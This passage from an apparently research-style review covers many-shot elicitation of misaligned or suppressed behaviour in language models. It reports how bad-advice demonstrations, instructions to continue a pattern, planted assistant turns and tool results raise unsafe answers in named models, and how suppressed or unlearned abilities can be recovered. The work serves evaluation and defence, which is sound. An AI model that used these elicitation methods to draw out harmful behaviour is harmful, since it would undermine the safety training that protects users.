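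A mixture of good and bad content had a weaker effect on unrelated questions. In another experiment, a search program picked eight documents for each question from a collection that was half bad and half safe. About a quarter of the documents picked for finance and nearly half of those for sports were bad. On questions within the field, an instruction to continue the pattern raised unsafe answers from 1.0% to 18.8% in finance and from 2.6% to 54.5% in sports. On the full set of 64 questions, the finance rate was 4.5% of coherent answers, and the difference from neutral framing was not statistically significant. A test that used only unrelated questions could therefore miss an effect that was clear on questions within the field.

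### Past assistant turns and tool results

In most of these experiments, the demonstrations were text inside a single message. Chat models also receive text through separate channels, including their own earlier turns and tool results (the outputs of programs they have called). Liu and colleagues placed the same bad answers in either the model's earlier turns or tool results, then ended with either a neutral message or an instruction to continue the pattern. They tested each combination with three sets of examples and the 35 new questions, for 105 answers per combination.

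| Model and field | Assistant turns, neutral | Assistant turns, continue | Tool results, neutral | Tool results, continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0.0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 0.0% | 35.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% |

Gemini followed the instruction about equally well for assistant turns and tool results, while Grok followed it only for assistant turns. An evaluator who put the examples in tool results would have found the effect in Gemini and almost none in Grok. The evidence for Grok's difference is not conclusive. The 95% intervals for the interaction exclude zero in both fields, but the significance tests gave p = 0.094 and 0.063 after correction for multiple comparisons.

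Demonstrations given as real assistant turns with a neutral ending had almost no effect on Gemini. On the same 35 questions, demonstrations written as text in one message produced misaligned answers 53–68% of the time. These results come from separate experiments, so other differences between the prompts may have contributed to the gap. Even so, a real conversation history may not always be the stronger way to present demonstrations.

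Claude Opus 5 showed the reverse of Grok's pattern on a different kind of task. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, gave the model a false colour code for an item and asked for the code, with the option to abstain. The model never adopted the false code when it appeared in an earlier assistant turn, in 22 scorable trials and then in 24 more. When the code appeared in a tool result, the model adopted it in 14 of 24 trials, but in only 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the test four days later.

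Bronder then announced both records in advance and put them in the final user message. The model now adopted the false code from plain text in all 60 trials and from a tool result in 57 of 60. The tool result's earlier advantage therefore depended on what Bronder compared it with, and a claim about one channel requires comparing it with more than one alternative. The outcome was a wrong answer to a lookup question, so the results provide little evidence about emergent misalignment.

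Models can also depart from planted assistant turns that conflict with their usual answers. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a fabricated earlier answer to a harmless question of taste, such as whether it preferred independent or blockbuster games. In 28% of cases the model moved away from the planted answer but, when asked, still identified the turn as its own. In a separate test with planted histories of seriously misaligned actions, it said 88% of them were not its own. That test included no genuine histories, so it doesn't measure how often the model would wrongly deny writing its own words.

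A mismatch in writing style mainly affected whether Claude noticed that the history was planted, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether it changed its answer. Both mismatches are likely when demonstrations come from another source, as the bad advice did in the role experiment. A null result from a planted history may therefore reflect how the model handles text that doesn't resemble its own.

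System messages, which developers use to give instructions that take priority over the user's, had an even stronger effect. Liu and colleagues started with user messages that told Gemini to continue the bad advice. Without changing those messages, they added a system message marking the examples as untrusted evidence. Misaligned answers fell from 40–56% to none out of 105 in each of four tests. Results from a product that adds its own system message may therefore not apply to the underlying model, and vice versa.

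### Models without a gap

The difference between demonstrations and documents was much smaller or absent in other models. Some tests in the table used a third kind of example, false beliefs stated as fact.

| Model | Examples | Answers per version | Demonstrations | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Finance | 32 | 40.6% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | Finance | 128 | 10.9% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | False beliefs | 128 | 12.5% | 0.0% |
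| Kimi K2.5 | Finance | 128 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | False beliefs | 128 | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Finance and false beliefs | 32 each | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Finance and false beliefs | 32 each | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | Finance and false beliefs | 32 each | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last three models almost certainly lack an effect as large as Gemini's in this format. They could have a smaller one, because a model with Kimi's misalignment rate of 6.2% would have about a 13% chance of giving no misaligned answers in 32. The screen also compared only two formats, demonstrations and documents. On Gemini, adding an explicit instruction to a log of past answers had raised the rate from 3.9% to 52.3%, so a model that gives no misaligned answers in one format may still give them in another.

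The field the examples come from also matters. With one set of eight examples on Gemini, bad medical advice produced misaligned answers only 4.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% for finance and 27.0% for sports. Someone who tested only medical advice could have counted Gemini among the models that showed little or no effect.

Liu and colleagues also tested open Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using up to 128 demonstrations. None gave misaligned answers consistently more often after demonstrations than after documents. Most refused to continue the pattern or became incoherent. Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning switched off, gave some misaligned answers after 128 examples of sports advice, but the rates were similar whether the examples were presented as demonstrations (9.6%) or documents (7.7%).

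### Effects that weaken with more examples

On Gemini, more demonstrations often reduced the effect. The next table shows the share of coherent answers that were misaligned as Liu and colleagues added demonstrations.

| Examples | Finance, demonstrations | False beliefs, demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.6% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 39.7% | 16.1% |
| 8 | 39.7% | 14.3% |
| 16 | 27.4% | 17.2% |
| 32 | 9.4% | 15.6% |
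| 48 | 14.1% | 9.4% |
| 64 | 7.8% | 12.7% |

Results for text shown as documents stayed at or near 0% throughout. The finance effect was strongest with two to eight demonstrations and had lost about four-fifths of its strength by 64. The false-belief effect was weak with two demonstrations and fairly steady from four onward.

A test with only the longest prompt would therefore have badly underestimated the finance effect. At 64 demonstrations, there would be about a 20% chance that none of 20 independent answers was misaligned. With two demonstrations, that chance would be about one in 30,000. A test with only short prompts would have underestimated how often Claude 2.0 complied, because it complied far more often after long ones. Neither short nor long prompts are a safe default, and an evaluator who tests several lengths should report the results for all of them, including the highest.

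Liu and colleagues don't attribute the decline to the number of demonstrations, because the sweep used a single collection of examples. The later examples may have been less effective, or the length of the prompt may have contributed. They did observe that refusals rose as the context grew.

Long prompts can increase refusals even without bad demonstrations. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), Claude Haiku's refusals on questions with a false premise rose from 0% to 89.6% as the context grew from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. Prompt length probably explains little of Gemini's decline. The bad financial answers in the format tests averaged about 34 words, so 64 of that length would total roughly 2,200 words plus the questions, near the bottom of that range. A more likely explanation is that many reckless answers in a row make the harmful pattern easier for the model to recognise, but the experiment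 did not test this.

Incoherent answers can produce a similar decline in other experiments. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a test that altered a model's internal activity to make it misaligned. As the intervention grew stronger, the misalignment rate rose to 45.4% and then fell because the model produced fewer coherent answers. At the next strength after the peak, 87% of the coherent answers were misaligned. The table's Gemini figures already exclude incoherent answers, so counting those as harmless can't explain Gemini's decline. Reporting refusals, incoherent answers and misaligned answers separately would make such cases easier to recognise.

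Performance on ordinary tasks can also peak well before the prompt reaches its maximum length. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) found that performance rose and then declined as examples accumulated, with a sharp drop beyond 900. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports that adding demonstrations helped at first but eventually made performance worse than with none. In *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 86.3% with 8 demonstrations to 82.3% with 400, and the longer prompts led to more formatting errors in the output.

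To separate the possible causes of a decline, an evaluator can draw several independent collections of examples and build short and long prompts from each. This would show whether the decline depends on one unlucky collection. The evaluator can also pad a short prompt with neutral text until it matches the length of the long one, which would show how much of the decline comes from length alone.

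## Bringing back a behaviour that training had suppressed

When a test doesn't find a behaviour, it is hard to tell whether the model lacks it or the test failed to elicit it. Arora and colleagues avoided most of this problem by training small models on five kinds of synthetic text, suppressing four of them with further training, and then trying to bring those four back with demonstrations. The models had learned all five kinds at the start, so if the demonstrations failed to bring one back, the model still had the ability unless the further training had erased it.

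### A law derived from Bayes' theorem

The researchers treat the model as if it began with a weight on each task it might be performing. Each demonstration raises the weight of the tasks that make it likely and lowers the weight of the others. For one target task and its alternatives, the probability of the next demonstrated answer after n demonstrations is

p(n) = [ρ₊ P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋ P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊ P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋ P₋^(Kn)]

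- ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the *task priors*, the weights on the target task and on the alternatives before any demonstrations.
- P₊ and P₋ are the *per-example probabilities*, how likely the target task and the alternatives make a demonstrated answer.
- K is the *learning efficiency*. With K = 1 each demonstration counts as one full update, and with K = 0.1 it takes ten to make one. This K has nothing to do with the floor in the power law.

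The formula is easier to read as a weighted average. If w is the current weight on the target task, then

p(n) = w P₊ + (1 − w) P₋, where w / (1 − w) = (ρ₊ / ρ₋) × (P₊ / P₋)^(Kn)

Further training could therefore suppress a behaviour in two ways. It could lower ρ₊, in which case the model needs more demonstrations but p(n) still ends up at P₊. It could also lower P₊, which damages what the model knows about the task in a way that no number of demonstrations can make up for.

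### How much each demonstration counts

Suppose a suppressed task has a prior of 1 in 1,000, there is one alternative, and K is 1. The odds start at 1 to 999. If each demonstration favours the suppressed task 2 to 1, the odds double with each one and become even after ln 999 / ln 2, or about 10 demonstrations. If each favours it only 1.1 to 1, reaching even odds takes ln 999 / ln 1.1, or about 72 demonstrations.

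| Demonstrations | Weight on the suppressed task, 2 to 1 | Weight on the suppressed task, 1.1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.16% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 0.26% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 0.67% |
| 72 | over 99.9% | 48.9% |
| 128 | over 99.9% | 99.5% |

If the model shows the behaviour as often as this weight implies, there is about a 51% chance that none of 100 answers would show it when the prompt contains 20 of the weaker demonstrations. With 20 of the stronger ones, nearly every answer would show it.

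The choice of demonstrations affects the ratio P₊ / P₋, which is the probability of a demonstration under the suppressed task divided by its probability under the alternative. In the kelvin example, suppose the suppressed task is "use kelvin everywhere" and the alternative is "use kelvin in scientific contexts". A kelvin answer to a laboratory question is likely under both tasks, with probabilities of perhaps 0.99 and 0.90, so the ratio is 1.1. For a question about an industrial freezer, the alternative might give kelvin only half the time, so the ratio is about 2.

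Stronger demonstrations also make the suppression look less effective. If training cuts the prior by another factor of ten, an evaluator using the stronger demonstrations needs 3 more of them, while one using the weaker set needs 24 more. The evaluator with the weaker set might conclude that the training had worked well, while the one with the stronger set might conclude that it had hardly worked.

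This arithmetic relies on strong assumptions. The derivation treats demonstrations as independent and identical, so it counts near-duplicates in full, even though redundant examples probably add less. A product of ratios is the same in any order, so the law can't account for the losses from sorting demonstrations by label. The law also implies that an ambiguous demonstration, with a ratio of 1, does no harm, but the small networks that Tong and colleagues trained did worse when ambiguous demonstrations were included.

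### Suppression in small models

Arora and colleagues generated their synthetic text with five hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between unseen states and emit symbols. All five were equally common in the training text. The language models used the GPT-2 design, with 1 to 16 layers and 8 to 114 million parameters. Each demonstration was a run of 3, 5, 8 or 10 symbols from one process, and the score was the probability the language model assigned to the correct last symbol.

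The models with one or two layers didn't learn from demonstrations even before suppression, so a null result from them would not be evidence about the effect of the suppression training. The useful comparisons start at three layers, or 22 million parameters.

To suppress four of the processes, the researchers either fine-tuned the models on text from the fifth alone or used direct preference optimisation (DPO), with text from the fifth as the preferred examples and text from the other four as the rejected ones. They then added demonstrations and fitted the law to the resulting curves.

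Small amounts of fine-tuning mainly changed the priors. Past a certain amount, the fitted prior shifted abruptly to the favoured process, and larger models needed more fine-tuning to reach that point. Per-example probabilities also changed, at about the same amount of fine-tuning in every model. Heavy fine-tuning therefore changed what the models had learned about the processes as well as their priors, so it is not certain that a heavily trained model still has the suppressed behaviour in hidden form.

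DPO changed the per-example probabilities of all five processes, and even lowered the probability of the favoured one. A changed prior therefore describes the effect of DPO less well than it describes the effect of light fine-tuning.

The paper presents recovery as curves and gives no threshold number of demonstrations for any model size. The models' 1,024-token window limits a prompt to about 93 runs of ten symbols or 256 runs of three. The study's most direct result on composition is that the fitted efficiency K generally rose with the length of the runs, so longer demonstrations each provided more evidence.

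When the researchers gave every model the same number of training steps, fine-tuning seemed to change the knowledge of small models much faster than that of large ones. Most of this difference disappeared when they matched the models on training compute, because the small models had been undertrained.

### Results on instruction-tuned models

The same researchers tested seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, on two reasoning datasets, three sets of yes-or-no personality questions and a set of harmful requests based on HarmBench. For each model and dataset, they built 50 prompts that filled a context window of 4,000 to about 8,200 tokens. They dropped the last tenth of the window because many models got worse there.

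The researchers also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction tuning had lowered the fitted priors of the unsafe behaviours, but with enough demonstrations the weight on those behaviours still approached its maximum. They concluded that instruction tuning changes the priors but not task knowledge.

The researchers' fitted values don't fully support this conclusion. If only the priors had changed, K and P₊ would be about the same in both versions. The researchers fitted answers for and against each trait together, and the ranges below cover both.

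| Dataset | K, base | K, instruct | P₊, base | P₊, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |

On the personality questions, the instruction-tuned model had a lower K but a much higher P₊, so it ended up following the demonstrated trait more reliably than the base model did. The lower K doesn't prove that it learned more slowly, because the evidence in each demonstration is K × ln(P₊ / P₋), and a larger ratio could offset the lower K. On harmful requests, P₊ fell by more than half. Taken literally, this means instruction tuning lowered the highest level the curve can reach.

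The harmful-request values are the least reliable in the table. The researchers measured only the probability of the opening words "Here is how", and every demonstrated answer began with them, so part of any rise could come from the model learning this opening, whether or not it would go on to comply. The law also fitted these curves badly. For Llama 3.1 8B, its error was 19% of the average probability, compared with about 2% on the personality questions, and for Gemma 2B the error was larger than the average probability itself. These relative errors are high partly because dividing by a small average inflates the error for rare behaviours.

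### Comparison with the power law

As on the synthetic data, the Bayesian law fitted the complete curves of the seven instruction-tuned models about as well as the alternatives. The logistic curve had the lowest average error of the four formulas, at 0.160, compared with 0.163 for the Bayesian law and 0.168 for the power law. Most differences between the formulas were not statistically significant.

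The Bayesian law's main advantage was in predicting results for long prompts from short ones on the synthetic data. It had the lowest error of the four formulas when fitted to only the first 5% of each curve, but this advantage disappeared when more of the curve was used. With the first 10%, the average error over the five model sizes was 0.044 for the Bayesian law and 0.042 for the power law, and with 20% the two were practically equal. For the instruction-tuned models the researchers fitted whole curves, so those results don't show that a few demonstrations would have predicted the effect of many.

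A good fit is also weak evidence about what happens inside a model. Arora and colleagues say their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove it, since formulas not based on Bayes' theorem fit equally well. The "prior" is a number that makes a curve match the data, and they did not look for it in the model's internal activity.

### Tests of the Bayesian account in 2025 and 2026

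Bigelow and colleagues kept the idea of priors and evidence but let later demonstrations count for less. They took this change from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), which models how networks trade off memorising their training tasks against finding general solutions. In their version,

log odds of the behaviour = b + γN^(1−α)

where b is the starting log odds, N is the number of demonstrations, γ sets the strength of the evidence and α sets how quickly it loses value. With α = 0 this is the same steady accumulation as in the two-task example.

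Diminishing returns greatly increase the number of weak demonstrations needed. If α is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, and the first demonstration has the same strength as before, the number needed for even odds is the square of the earlier number. The 2-to-1 set then needs about 99 demonstrations and the 1.1-to-1 set about 5,250, which is 53 times as many rather than seven. The second set would no longer fit in many context windows.

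The researchers tested this formula on five personality traits. They also steered the models by adding a fixed direction to their internal activity, which in their account shifts b but does not change the evidence. They used the formula to predict how many demonstrations would make a trait more likely than not. The predictions correlated with the measured numbers at 0.97 on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-9B, and at 0.91 on Qwen-2.5-7B. Llama 3.1 70B needed only a few demonstrations to adopt a trait.

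These predictions are easier than they may sound, because the researchers left out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time and fitted the formula to the rest, using averages over 100 prompts. They did not predict a new behaviour or a new kind of demonstration, so an evaluator would still have to measure part of the curve for each composition.

Coin-flipping experiments are a stricter check because the correct Bayesian answer is known. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models broadly updated as Bayes' theorem requires and that most errors came from poor priors. *BayesBench* (2026) found errors in the updates themselves. It gave models 100 flips one at a time and asked them to predict the next one. After 15 heads in 20 flips, a Bayesian learner with no initial preference would give heads a 73% chance on the next flip. Smaller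 models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often moved too far toward 0% or 100%. The same demonstrations can therefore shift different models by different amounts, so efficiency measured on one model is a poor guide to another's.

The most serious conflict with the law comes from *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026). On its noise-free tasks, the Bayesian reference gained a correct answer 406 times and lost one 46 times, always at the first or second example, and it recovered every loss by the end. Language models lost correct answers as further consistent examples arrived, which a Bayesian learner can't do once the examples have determined the answer. A task's difficulty for the models was also only weakly related to its difficulty for the reference.

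The law of Arora and colleagues has the same limitation, because when the demonstrations favour the target task, p(n) can only rise. The law therefore can't describe how Gemini's response to bad financial advice weakened as the number of demonstrations grew.

### Other models with a hidden ability

Researchers also create known positives through unlearning, further training meant to remove particular knowledge. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) used unlearning to lower a Yi-6B model's score on some material from 78.90 to zero. Five demonstrations from the same material raised the score only to 0.01, but retraining raised it to 78.21. An evaluator who relied on the demonstrations would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

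Five demonstrations are very few for bringing back a suppressed behaviour. In the two-task example, five 2-to-1 demonstrations leave the suppressed task with a weight of 3%. Retraining is also an imperfect test of what a model still knows, because it can reteach what the model has lost.

Scores from direct questions are no better at separating the two cases. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) describes two unlearned versions of one model that both scored about 25% when asked directly. Under the most effective recovery method, one scored 28% and the other 60%.

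The choice of examples also affects whether retraining restores forgotten material. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), fine-tuning on examples in the same format as the forgotten material restored it even when they were about different people or things, while examples about the same people or things in a different format did not. The experiment didn't test prompts, but if they behave similarly, an evaluator who matched only the topic could miss knowledge that a matching format would bring out.

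A password gives firmer proof that the ability survived. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trained models to show certain capabilities only when the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often unlocked these capabilities without the password, even when the demonstrations came from a restricted domain. An evaluator can also test a many-shot prompt on such a model. If the model succeeds with the password but fails with the demonstrations, the failure is a false negative caused by the prompt.

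## Which choices to vary before a null result counts

For most models, unlike password-locked ones, evaluators have no independent proof that an ability is there. A null result is then more convincing if they tried many sets of demonstrations, the sets differed widely, and the same test finds the behaviour in a model known to have it.

### Counting sets instead of answers

Suppose an evaluator collects 300 answers using one set of demonstrations and never sees the behaviour. A behaviour with a true rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance of not appearing in 300 independent answers, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 1%. But this bound applies only to that set. If its demonstrations came from a topic or writer poorly suited to eliciting the behaviour, another 300 answers from the same set would not reveal the problem.

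To learn about other sets, the evaluator has to draw several. If a share q of all possible sets would bring out the behaviour, the chance that m independently drawn sets all fail is (1 − q)ᵐ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper bound:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/m)

| Independent sets, none of which works | 95% upper bound on the share that would |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

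These figures assume that the evaluator always recognises a set that works. With few answers per set, that may not happen. If a working set is one that brings out the behaviour in at least a share r of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in k answers is at least d = 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ, and the bound becomes

q = (1 − 0.05^(1/m)) / d

The next table shows different ways of dividing 300 answers among sets when r is 10%.

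| Sets | Answers per set | Upper bound on the share of working sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 95% |
| 10 | 30 | 27% |
| 30 | 10 | 15% |
| 60 | 5 | 12% |
| 300 | 1 | 10% |

Spreading the answers over more sets always lowers the bound, but most of the drop comes from the first few dozen sets. The bound also depends heavily on r. If r is 1%, meaning a set counts as working when it brings out the behaviour in just 1% of answers, ten sets with 30 answers each give a bound of 99%, which rules out almost nothing.

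The sets must also be independent draws from the population the evaluator wants to describe. Ten sets drawn at random from one pool of 600 demonstrations support a bound for that pool, but not for demonstrations by other writers or on other topics, which the pool doesn't contain.

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) gives an idea of how much demonstration sets can differ. The researchers tested models that take images as well as text. In one task, the model counts an animal's legs in a picture. The researchers had edited some of the pictures, for example to show a peacock with three legs, and models often gave the usual number for the species instead of the number shown. For each task and prompt length, the researchers drew ten sets of demonstrations and used each set for every test question. They balanced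 the answers within each set as far as possible, so a model could not improve just by repeating the most common answer.

Qwen3-VL 32B's average counting accuracy rose from 33.0% without demonstrations to 53.7% with 16, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points across the ten sets of demonstrations. If scores follow a normal distribution, about 8% of sets would not improve accuracy. On a task about which way an object faces, accuracy rose from 77.5% to 84.2%, with a standard deviation of 8.5 points. Under the same assumption, an evaluator who tried only one set would have had about a 22% chance of finding no benefit on this task.

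The model answered each question only once per set, so the spread includes some sampling noise. Even if only 100 of the 200 counting images served as test questions, sampling noise alone would produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points. Most of the spread in counting must therefore come from differences between the sets.

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which draws a similar distinction between accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions and accuracy on the wider population of questions like them. The second has wider confidence intervals because it allows for the choice of questions, and two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. Similarly, a rate measured on ten sets of demonstrations is a more certain estimate for those ten sets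 than for sets in general.

Even a low bound may not be reassuring if users can keep trying. If 4% of sets work, someone who tries 60 random sets has a 91% chance of finding at least one that works. An evaluator worried about determined users should therefore also search for the strongest set, as Wan and colleagues did for reasoning tasks. The evaluator should report the search results separately, because the formula for the bound applies only to sets drawn at random.

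### Priorities for base and safety-trained models

The table gives a minimum test for each choice and ranks the choices by how urgently an evaluator should vary them, with 1 being the most urgent. The ranking is a judgement, since no study has varied all six choices on the same model.

| Choice | Minimum test | Base model | Safety-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Have two different writers answer the same questions. | 2 | 5 |
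| Topic match | Use some sets close to the final question and others far from it. | 4 | 3 |
| Diversity | Compare one topic with several, and include cases that rule out rival rules. | 3 | 4 |
| Order | Shuffle every set, and try several orders if there are rationales. | 5 | 6 |
| Format | Try two layouts, after checking that the likeliest next tokens could begin an answer. | 1 | 2 |
| Framing | Present the examples as behaviour to continue, with and without an instruction to do so. | 6 | 1 |

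For base models, format is the first choice to vary, because even a trailing space in a prompt can lower scores. Source comes second, since random labels can do much worse than gold ones. Diversity is third because when the demonstrations all fit several rules, adding more like them can still leave the intended rule unclear. Topic and order rank lower because the benefit of matching topics shrinks in long labelling prompts and shuffling avoids the worst effects of order. Framing ranks last only because the main experiments on it used chat models.

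For reasoning tasks, even on base models, the evaluator should also test small subsets and compare rationales from two sources at the longest prompt length.

For safety-trained models, framing is the first choice to vary because Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave misaligned answers after seeing bad advice as demonstrations, but almost never after seeing the same advice as documents. Format is second because unfamiliar speaker labels alone could produce a null result on Llama 3.1 8B. Topic match and diversity come next, but their ranking relative to each other is uncertain because the main test on Claude 2.0 changed both at once. Source is fifth because nobody has tested it separately for behaviours that models refuse, and a later experiment could easily move it up. The order of the demonstrations is last because there are no labels to group when every demonstration shows the same behaviour.

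### Testing 16 combinations out of 32

Suppose a weather service has trained a chat model to give temperatures only in Celsius, and an evaluator wants to know whether demonstrations can make the model use kelvin. The evaluator shuffles the demonstrations in every set and tries two settings for each of the other five choices.

| Choice | Setting −1 | Setting +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | An earlier model by the same developer | Another developer's model |
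| Topic match | Far from the final questions | Close to them |
| Diversity | One topic | Several topics |
| Format | Question-and-answer text | Chat turns |
| Framing | Demonstrations alone | Demonstrations with an instruction to continue the pattern |

Both settings of each choice should have a real chance of working. Comparing demonstrations with neutral documents is useful for studying framing, but in a search for kelvin it would use half the test on a version that is probably weak.

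Five choices with two settings each make 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The evaluator can test a balanced half of them by choosing the first four settings freely and making the fifth equal to their product:

framing = source × topic match × diversity × format

If the first four are all +1, framing is +1. If exactly one of them is −1, framing is −1. The 16 combinations that follow this rule include each setting eight times and each pair of settings from two different choices four times.

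The main effect of a choice is the average result for its eight +1 combinations minus the average for its eight −1 combinations. The interaction between two choices is the average for the eight combinations where their settings match minus the average for the eight where they differ. Sixteen results are just enough to estimate the overall average, five main effects and ten pairwise interactions, so estimating noise as well requires at least two independent sets per combination.

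The half-size test cannot separate some effects from each other. Its estimate of the interaction between source and topic match also includes the three-way interaction of diversity, format and framing, and the same is true of every other pair and the remaining three choices. Each main effect is likewise combined with a four-way interaction. The estimates are therefore reliable only if interactions among three or more choices are negligible, which nobody has checked for many-shot prompts. If the half-size test finds an effect, running the other 16 combinations can separate the explanations.

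The design depends less on this assumption when the goal is only to find a behaviour. Every combination of three settings appears twice and every combination of four appears once, so if a behaviour needs up to four particular settings, the test includes them together. If it needs all five, the test has a one in two chance of including the right combination. Changing one choice at a time from a fixed starting point takes only six combinations but would miss interactions like the one between bad advice and an instruction to continue it.

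If none of the 16 combinations elicits the behaviour, the design has still covered many kinds of prompt, but the rates can't be used to estimate the effect of each choice. Any information about which choices helped has to come from the negative log-likelihood (NLL).

### Prompt lengths and fitted curves

Since neither short nor long prompts are a safe default, the evaluator should test each set of demonstrations at several lengths. The simplest way is to build the longest prompt first, then drop demonstrations to make the shorter ones. Prompts made from the same set count as one set because they share demonstrations.

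The vision-language study also found models that got worse with longer prompts. On the harder images, Qwen3.5 4B improved with 4 demonstrations and then declined with 16. Wang and colleagues suggest that context length may be responsible, since 16 or 32 demonstrations with images can take more than 100,000 tokens.

Measuring NLL at each length can show whether the demonstrations have any effect before the rate changes. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports related evidence from the training of OLMo-2-7B, an open base model. They gave the model a task with a correct answer and a tempting wrong one, and measured which part of the prompt most affected the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. Between 336 billion and 630 billion training tokens, the question began to affect this gap more than the misleading example did. An evaluator who looked only at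 accuracy would have missed this change, because accuracy on a four-way choice did not pass chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model could not reliably write the answer unaided until about 3.6 trillion.

A curve fitted to the NLLs may not reliably predict what a longer prompt would do. For example, if the mean NLL is 8.0 with 4 demonstrations and 6.0 with 16, a power law with no floor and one with a floor of 4 both fit the two points exactly, but they predict different NLLs for longer prompts.

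| Demonstrations | NLL, no floor | NLL, floor of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 16 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 64 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 256 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| 1,024 | 2.5 | 4.3 |

If every question has the same NLL, the stated answer has a probability of about 8% at 1,024 demonstrations on the first curve and 1.4% on the second. A sample of 100 answers would almost certainly include it on the first curve, but would miss it about 24% of the time on the second. Measuring at 64 demonstrations would help to tell the curves apart, but neither curve allows for an effect that weakens in long prompts. An evaluator can use a fitted curve to help choose which length to test next, but should report a null result only for the lengths tested.

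### Positive controls

A positive control runs the whole test on a model known to have the behaviour, such as one trained to suppress it. The suppression should be hard to undo, because eliciting the behaviour after two demonstrations is only weak evidence that the test could find a well-hidden behaviour. An evaluator could therefore train several copies with increasing amounts of suppression and report the strongest suppression that the test overcame.

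Demonstrations may also be the wrong tool for eliciting some hidden abilities. *The Elicitation Game* tested ways of recovering abilities that models revealed only after a password, and fine-tuning worked best. An evaluator who can change the model's weights should therefore try fine-tuning before concluding that an ability is absent.

Success on a related task can serve as a weaker control. After finding that demonstrations helped models count legs, Wang and colleagues tried pictures of 8 to 16 simple shapes, where knowledge about animals couldn't mislead the models. The effect varied with the number of shapes, and for some numbers, including 10 and 15, accuracy was lower with demonstrations than without them. The researchers conclude that demonstrations can redirect a reliable ability but don't consistently strengthen a weak one. The success with legs makes this failure more informative,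 because it shows that the models can learn from demonstrations with images. A longer or better set of demonstrations might still help with shapes.

An earlier null result on the same subject may have been a false negative. Vo and colleagues reported that demonstrations helped little on pictures that conflict with common knowledge. Wang and colleagues attribute this to too few demonstrations and too little variety in the answers. Their own gains support this explanation, but they changed several parts of the test, so the gains don't show which change mattered.

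### Safe demonstrations of the same length

A prompt's length can change a model's answers, whatever the prompt contains. To separate the effect of content from that of length, Wang and colleagues compared several kinds of prompt on the leg-counting task with Qwen3-VL 32B. All but one had 16 demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1% |
| Counting animals' legs | 54.4% |
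| Counting simple shapes | 43.5% |
| Naming animals' colours | 34.6% |
| Naming the shapes of traffic signs | 25.2% |
| Counting legs, with blank images | 28.4% |

The standard demonstrations raised accuracy by 22.3 points over no demonstrations and by 26.0 points over blank images, so the blank images themselves lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. If useful content had added only 3.7 points, the two effects could have cancelled out, and the comparison with no demonstrations would have looked like a null result.

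For the weather model, the matching control uses the same questions with Celsius answers of about the same length. The evaluator then asks ordinary questions after each prompt. If the model refuses or becomes incoherent after either, the prompt is interfering with its answers, and the absence of kelvin is weak evidence.

Shuffling the answers among the demonstrations can show whether the model uses their content at all. On simple images, 32 shuffled demonstrations lowered the accuracy of the largest Qwen3-VL model from 81.1% to 57.5%. The smallest model barely changed, from 63.7% to 63.4%, which suggests that it made little use of how questions and answers matched. A null result from such a model is better evidence about how it handles demonstrations than about the behaviour. This check needs demonstrations whose answers differ, so it works for temperatures but not for a behaviour with one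 fixed answer.

### Telling copying from rule-following

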